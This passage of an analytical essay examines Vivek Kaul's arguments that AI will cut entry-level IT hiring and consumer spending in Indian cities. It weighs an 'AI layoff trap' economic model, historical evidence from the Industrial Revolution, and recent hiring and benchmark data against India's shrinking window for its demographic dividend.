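Executives disagree about how AI will affect jobs. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told Fortune (2026) that he expects no immediate effect on headcount, because clients need years of work to modernise their systems before AI can simplify them. His company sells that work, so he has an interest in saying so. Nithin Kamath, founder of the stockbroker Zerodha, says companies are getting more done with fewer people and worries most about new graduates, according to Hindustan Times' *Nithin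 Kamath flags AI impact on fresher hiring* (2026).

Most plausibly, the end of the boom and weak demand caused most of the fall, and AI is now helping to keep hiring low. Kaul is more careful in his earlier essay, where he calls AI "one possible explanation" for the companies' weak hiring. In the June essay he treats it as the main explanation.

### A small number of jobs

Kaul does not compare the lost IT jobs with the number of jobs India needs. If technology companies hire 260,000 fewer freshers a year than in 2021-22, the loss equals about 3% of the nearly 8 million non-farm jobs the government says India must create each year. Using the higher estimate of peak hiring, the loss is 480,000, or 6%. Both figures overstate AI's effect, because 2021-22 was a boom year and AI did not cause the whole fall.

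The loss of first jobs is serious for engineering graduates but minor for India's demographic dividend, unless each lost job leads to other job losses. Kaul's larger claim is that it does, because lost jobs reduce spending.

### The AI layoff trap

Kaul introduces the argument with the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what is good for one person or firm is good for everyone. One company that replaces workers with AI cuts its costs and keeps its customers, but if every company does it, many of those customers have no wages to spend. He takes the formal version of the argument from *The AI Layoff Trap*, by two American academics, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026).

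Their model has a single industry of identical firms that share total sales equally. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to hand to AI. AI is cheaper than a worker, but each additional task is harder to hand over. Workers spend part of their wages on the industry's product, while owners spend nothing on it. Some workers who lose their jobs find other income, but not enough to fully replace their wages.

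An example with their illustrative values shows how the trap works. Suppose a worker costs 100 rupees and AI does the same task for 30, a saving of 70. The worker used to spend half of the 100 rupees on the industry's product and recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere, so the industry loses 35 rupees of sales. If there are seven firms, the one that automates loses only 5 of those 35 rupees and its six rivals lose the other 30. That firm gains 65 rupees, while the industry as a whole gains 35.

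Each firm automates tasks until the next one is so hard to automate that the firm itself would gain nothing from it. The share of tasks it automates is (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, where *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* is the lost sales, *N* is the number of firms and *k* measures how quickly the tasks get harder. The share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. If *k* is 100 rupees, firms in the example automate 65% of tasks, when 35% would be best for them all.

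The outcome is worse when the saving is small. If AI costs 70 rupees, a firm saves 30 and loses 5 in sales, so it still automates. Once all seven have done so, each has saved 30 rupees and lost 35 on every task, and all would have earned more by keeping their workers. Firms that foresee this still automate, because each earns more by automating whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss, so it would not over-automate.

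Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. A universal basic income supports people's spending, but neither it nor a tax on profits changes a firm's reason to automate. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits shrink the problem without removing it. Firms could agree to automate less, but such agreements collapse because each firm gains by breaking them. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that rivals lose as a result, works fully. In the first example the tax is 30 rupees, which reduces the firm's gain from 65 rupees to 35, the same as the industry's gain. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, and as more displaced workers found good jobs, the tax could fall.

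The result depends on displaced workers losing income overall. If they moved into better-paid work, automation would raise sales, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think losses are more likely, because workers who lost their jobs in past upheavals suffered large, lasting falls in earnings. But they describe their work as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

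### Bengaluru, Pune and Hyderabad

Kaul applies the argument to three cities that he says "basically have been running on the consumption carried out by IT employees". He asks who will buy the smartphones, order the food, take the flights and repay the loans if millions of entry-level jobs disappear. He does not estimate how much of these cities' spending comes from IT salaries.

The model fits Indian IT less well than Kaul implies. In the model, firms lose sales because their workers are also their customers. But Indian IT companies earn most of their revenue abroad, and a junior programmer in Pune does not buy outsourcing services from Infosys. When Infosys hires fewer new graduates, local landlords, restaurants and shops lose business, but Infosys and its rivals lose little. Kaul partly acknowledges this when he writes that workers buy what firms produce, "though not necessarily from the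 same ones".

Kaul's worry about the cities still holds despite the objection, since an IT company has even less reason to hold back from automating when the damage falls entirely on other businesses. The automation tax is harder to apply to India. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that if only one country taxes automation, it could drive it offshore, and India's IT companies compete for foreign clients who could take their work elsewhere or automate it themselves.

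The effect on spending would also build slowly. If each of the 260,000 missing freshers would have earned 400,000 rupees a year, their lost pay in the first year would be about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), less than half a per cent of the industry's revenue. The loss would grow each year that hiring stayed low, as more freshers went unhired and the earlier ones missed promotions. But many would find other work, so the true loss would be smaller.

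If each missing IT job would also have supported two others in the city, the yearly loss would be 780,000 jobs, about a tenth of what India needs. The figure of two is only an assumption. Ravindran and colleagues also expect job losses in IT and call centres to reduce the local spending that supports informal workers, but they do not measure this effect. The top five companies are still adding staff, so spending in the cities has probably grown less than it would have, rather than fallen.

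## How fast does Kaul expect job losses, and could new jobs replace the old ones?

Kaul gives no dates in his warning about lost spending, but he had discussed timing a few months earlier, in a two-part series for Newslaundry in March and April 2026. In the first part, he argues that AI's promoters exaggerate how quickly it will change the economy. In the second, he argues that AI will still destroy jobs, gradually until about 2030, and that nothing guarantees new ones.

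### Why Kaul thinks AI will spread slowly

Kaul (2026), in *The hype around AI is a trillion-dollar lie*, bases his case on Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. He also borrows the writer Richard Susskind's distinction between a technology's advance and its adoption. Engineers may improve AI quickly, while cost, regulation, habit or ethical worries delay firms' use of it for years.

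His main examples are the steam engine and the tractor. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but the engineer John Smeaton thought nobody had the tools or skills to build it precisely enough. In 1800 British factories still used three times as much water power as coal power, and the engine's main boost to productivity came about eight decades after its invention. American farmers were slow to buy tractors because farm labour was cheap. In 1921 they had 17 million horses and only 246,139 tractors.

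The tractor is a better guide to AI's spread in India than the steam engine. Where wages are low, a machine has to be very cheap to be worth buying, and an Indian call-centre agent costs only about twice as much as an AI voice service. A mill owner who wanted steam power had to install a large machine that few people could make, but a company in Pune can use AI on computers it already owns.

Kaul relies on two estimates of the returns on AI. A 2025 report from Project NANDA, at the MIT Media Lab, found that 95% of organisations were getting no return on generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. Gartner found that one AI investment in five delivers a measurable return. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an organisation with several projects should be more likely to have a success than any single project. The NANDA researchers interviewed people at only 52 organisations,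 though they also reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. Kaul concedes that low early returns are normal, since businesses also took years to profit from electricity and computers.

Past forecasts give him better support. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. In *Why Robots Are Not Going to Screw Humans*, Kaul (2017) doubted a prediction by the American firm HfS Research that Indian IT companies would lose about 640,000 jobs to automation by 2021. Instead, the companies recruited in record numbers in 2021-22.

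### Why he expects jobs to go anyway

Slow adoption delays job losses but doesn't prevent them. In the second part, Kaul expects the effect to be "incremental rather than big bang" over the next few years, possibly until the end of the decade, and to keep adding up after that. He lists data analysts, copywriters, translators, call-centre agents and junior programmers among those at risk. He also cites a brief by the International Labour Organisation, a United Nations agency, on exposure to generative AI, meaning how far it could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. The agency found that 29% of occupations dominated by women are exposed, compared with 16% of those dominated by men.

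Kaul expects companies to hire fewer young people rather than dismiss staff in large numbers. He made the same prediction about IT companies in July 2017, in *Who Will Survive the Coming Jobs Crisis?*, arguing that mass dismissals in India attract politicians and bad publicity. He was right about hiring, though the nearly 20,000 layoffs at TCS in 2025 suggest that bad publicity deters companies less than he thought.

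The hype can also eliminate jobs before the technology works well. According to Kaul, chief executives keep spending on AI because they will probably keep their jobs if they fail along with everyone else, but not if they stay out and their rivals succeed. They also like the idea of cutting costs, and they can use the possibility of a cheap replacement to hold down pay. A company could therefore stop recruiting because it expects savings that never arrive. It can reverse the decision later, as Klarna did, but that won't make up for the two years of recruitment a graduate might have missed.

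The two essays are less consistent about the returns from AI. A company that successfully replaces a salaried worker with cheaper software should see its costs fall, so if 95% of organisations gain nothing, few of them can be replacing many workers. Either the 95% figure is too high, or AI explains less of the fall in hiring than Kaul suggests in the second essay.

Kaul acknowledges that Amara's law gives no dates, so it can't be used to predict how fast jobs will disappear. It is consistent with slow losses, which would mean the short run is continuing, and with fast losses, which would mean the long run has begun. Kaul's estimate of about 2030 is more useful because later evidence can contradict it.

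Kaul says less about what happens next, but he quotes Susskind's view that professional firms will eventually compete mainly with their own clients, who will use AI to do the work themselves. For India, this could matter more than automation inside Infosys or TCS. An outsourcing company that replaces its junior staff still has a business, with senior staff and local offices, but if a New York bank no longer needs outsourced software, the company loses the whole contract.

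### What happened in the Industrial Revolution

Kaul agrees with optimists that earlier technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He gives the example of carriage drivers and horse breeders, who lost their work while railways and car factories hired. But he argues that the new jobs took a long time to come and often went to different people.

He takes his evidence from books by economists and historians. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo write that the real wages of British manual workers almost halved between 1755 and 1802, and returned to their 1755 level only in 1820. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson estimate that the average working year lengthened from about 2,760 hours in the mid-eighteenth century to 3,115 in 1800, and to 3,366 three decades later. Carl Benedikt Frey describes how machines, often tended by children, replaced skilled artisans.

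Kaul says conditions improved when inventions began to raise the demand for workers instead of replacing them. Railways needed people to build, maintain and run them, and they opened up trade for other industries. Telephone exchanges later employed large numbers of women. Governments expanded education and laid the foundations of the welfare state. Kaul thinks they did so partly because they feared the revolution Karl Marx had predicted.

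The wage figures don't prove that machines caused all the hardship. Wages began falling in 1755, before the main spinning machines of the 1760s, and war and bad harvests raised food prices around 1800. Kaul's steam-engine example also shows that Britain had little coal-powered machinery at the time, although many textile mills ran on water. Economic historians use "Engels' pause" for a milder version of this pattern, in which output rose while ordinary workers' wages stagnated. Prokerala's *AI is a game-changer, but fallout for job market needs deft handling* (2026) reports a warning that AI could cause another such pause.

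But Kaul's argument requires only that wages can lag behind technology for decades, and stagnant wages would be enough to support that. He also argues that a recovery might not come at all this time, because profitable companies may invest in more labour-saving technology and AI may take over the new jobs too. He thinks companies no longer share gains with workers as they once did. American workers received 67–70% of national income for most of the twentieth century but only 57% in 2023.

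The argument that AI could also do the new jobs is the most important of these, because the railways created jobs for clerks and station staff that a locomotive could not do. AI can already write software and answer customers, so it may be able to do much of the office work that a new industry creates. It is less likely to do the physical work soon.

Kaul has also become less confident that governments will intervene. In January 2017 he called it "stupid to assume" that they would do nothing if robots took many jobs, and a month later he wrote approvingly of Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. By 2026 he was asking whether governments would get involved at all and arguing that they no longer feared revolution. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has proposed a similar tax on AI tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, according to Business Today's *AI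 Jobocalypse* (2026).

### Can workers retrain?

Companies and governments usually advise people whose jobs are at risk to learn new skills. Kaul asks what a 23-year-old data analyst is supposed to learn. Retraining takes time and money, and some people cannot do it. His more fundamental objection, again from Susskind, is that a course can prepare people only for what AI can do today, while AI keeps improving. In the June essay, Kaul notes that AI sometimes improves by using information from current employees, so workers may be helping to train their replacements.

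This objection seems to conflict with his argument that AI will spread slowly. If firms need years to adopt a new system, the skills taught in a six-month course should be useful for a while before the system makes them obsolete. Distinguishing how fast AI improves from how fast firms adopt it resolves part of the conflict. A student choosing a three-year degree has to guess what AI will be able to do by the end of it, even if most employers will still be using older systems then.

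The objection is strong against courses in particular AI tools, such as the six-week course in writing prompts that Kaul mocks. It is weaker against training for work that AI cannot easily do, such as nursing or electrical repairs. But jobs that are safe from AI aren't always good jobs. In his July 2017 column, Kaul quoted the journalist Edward Luce's observation that some of the lowest-paid jobs, in barbershops and nail salons, would be among the safest. An engineering graduate who retrains as a barber still doesn't have the kind of job that Kaul says India lacks.

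In April, Kaul said he was reasonably sure that AI would destroy jobs, "but whether jobs will be created in parallel, I don't know", according to Newslaundry's *AI's 'magical' future*.

### Is AI moving faster than he expected?

AI's abilities have improved much faster than Kaul's historical examples would suggest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

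This makes the 95% figure a poor guide to the next few years, because it describes the results companies got from much weaker systems. It also strengthens the case against retraining, since someone who began a one-year course in freelance design or data work in October 2025 would have finished in a very different market.

The index is weak evidence of how quickly firms adopt AI, though. If an agent succeeds on 41% of projects, a client still needs someone to check its work. Many jobs also involve dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for mistakes, which separate projects don't test. The index therefore contradicts any suggestion that AI is improving slowly, but it doesn't contradict Kaul's claim that firms are slow to use it.

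Payroll data give a more direct test. Kaul cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who studied American workers, though Kaul doesn't mention the country. They allowed for shocks that hit whole firms and found that employers adjusted by employing fewer young people rather than paying them less. The falls were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than helping people do it, which supports the distinction Kaul draws from the Industrial Revolution.

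In an August 2026 revision, with data through June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 19%. This means that employment was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed work, not that 19% of the jobs disappeared. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. In India, by contrast, IT companies have recently been shedding mid-career staff.

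The cause is still open to dispute. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT can't have caused the earliest part of any such fall, which came before its release. But a gap that keeps widening more than three years later is harder to attribute to the end of the pandemic boom.

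Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses in the American economy as a whole, and Hindustan Times' *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here* (2026) describes AI's first effects on employment as positive. Acemoglu, whose work Kaul relies on heavily, expects only 5% of jobs to change in ten years, according to Business Today's *AI won't take your job anytime soon* (2026). These findings are compatible with the 19% gap, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of any workforce. They also match Kaul's prediction of few mass layoffs but fewer first jobs. The main reason to doubt that losses will remain gradual until 2030 is how fast AI is improving.

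### Forecasts for Indian jobs

Vinod Khosla, an Indian-born venture capitalist in California, is far more pessimistic about timing. Kaul quotes his 2026 prediction that AI will take over 80% of jobs in three to five years, and notes that Khosla said something similar in 2016. If India's technology industry lost that share of its jobs, it would lose about 4.8 million of its 5.95 million employees by 2031, or nearly a million a year. The industry was still adding staff in 2025-26. Kaul also points out that investors in AI benefit when people believe such predictions.

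Rajan's view is close to Kaul's. According to Business Today, he thinks the risk to IT services and back offices is real but expects the transition to be gradual.

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, says in its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) that India could either lose technology jobs by 2031 or create new ones, depending on choices made now. It counts more than 9 million people in technology and customer service, and wants India to supply AI workers to the world. In a foreword, NITI Aayog argues that people who can use AI will replace those who can't, and that unheard-of jobs will appear. Kaul's objections apply to this plan because it depends on training people for jobs that nobody can yet describe. NITI Aayog also prepared the roadmap with the trade association Nasscom and the consultancy BCG, which both have reasons to prefer the hopeful outcome.

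In *AI won't create India's jobs crisis, but it could deepen it*, Mahajan, Sharma and Wadhwa (2026) of Ashoka University, near Delhi, argue that educated young people already had too few middle-skill jobs to apply for. They add that AI now threatens office work as well. According to a summary by ICPP, the university's policy centre, they want India to create more productive non-farm jobs and more work that technology complements, and they support targeted training in AI.

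This is the most convincing of the forecasts, because it doesn't depend on a particular date or on how much AI contributed to the fall in IT hiring. It also connects Kaul's older columns to his newer ones more clearly than he does. Because factories didn't absorb millions of young people, the loss of some IT jobs is more than a problem for engineers; it removes one of the few routes to a good salary.

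### Is AI badly timed for a young country?

Kaul suggests that in the very long run AI might arrive "just in time" for countries with shrinking populations. He expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion to 700 million by 2100, and quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that robots will come to China at the right moment. Kaul had also quoted it in January 2017.

Nageswaran, India's chief economic adviser, has drawn the opposite conclusion for his own country. Semafor's *India warns over AI's threat to youth population* (2026) reports that he told a summit in Delhi in February 2026 that AI would help rich countries with ageing populations by making their workers more productive, but would cause difficulties for countries that are still growing. New Kerala's *India's AI Future Demands Urgent Action on Jobs, Warns Top Economist* (2026) reports that he thinks deliberate policy,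 including better education and training, will decide the outcome.

Kaul does not appear to have made the same argument about India and AI. It is absent from both Newslaundry essays, Newslaundry's account of the April interview, and his June and July essays. He comes closest in *Robots Don't Take Toilet Breaks*, an October 2017 column about factories, where he sets the million young Indians who join the workforce each month, "our 'so called' demographic dividend", against employers' preference for machines. Over the 35 years to 2014-15, value added in Indian industry grew by 8% a year and employment by only 1.9%. BasisPoint Insight's *The Case For a Robot Tax* makes the link to AI explicit, warning that AI could "destroy the demographic dividend" by turning India away from its main advantage, its large supply of labour.

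The contrast between China and India also depends on how quickly robots replace workers. If China's population fell from 1.4 billion to 700 million by 2100, it would shrink by slightly less than 1% a year. Scroll, an Indian news site, cites a Barclays estimate that humanoid robots could replace almost two-thirds of China's labour force by 2035. If that happened, robots would take jobs decades before the population had shrunk enough to offset the losses, and China would have mass unemployment too. Slower automation would suit China but could still hurt India, which hopes to win factory work as Chinese labour becomes scarce. If robots do that work in China, fewer factories will have a reason to move.

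India has little time left to benefit from its demographic dividend. Sangeetha (2026) writes in *India Has Just 25 Years To Turn Demographic Opportunity Into Economic Dividend* that the ratio of dependants to working-age people began falling around 2010-13 and should reach its lowest point around 2039-40. The 25 years in the title are roughly the length of the whole period, about half of which has passed. The economist Santosh Mehrotra told Warrier (2026), in *India Has Only 15 More Years Left*, that 15 years remain, which is the top of Nageswaran's range of 10 to 15.

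Kaul thinks AI may create new kinds of work in "a decade or two or more". Even a decade would use up most of the time India has left to benefit from its demographic dividend. A graduate who is 22 today will be 36 in 2040, and employers in a new industry that starts hiring then will probably prefer someone younger.
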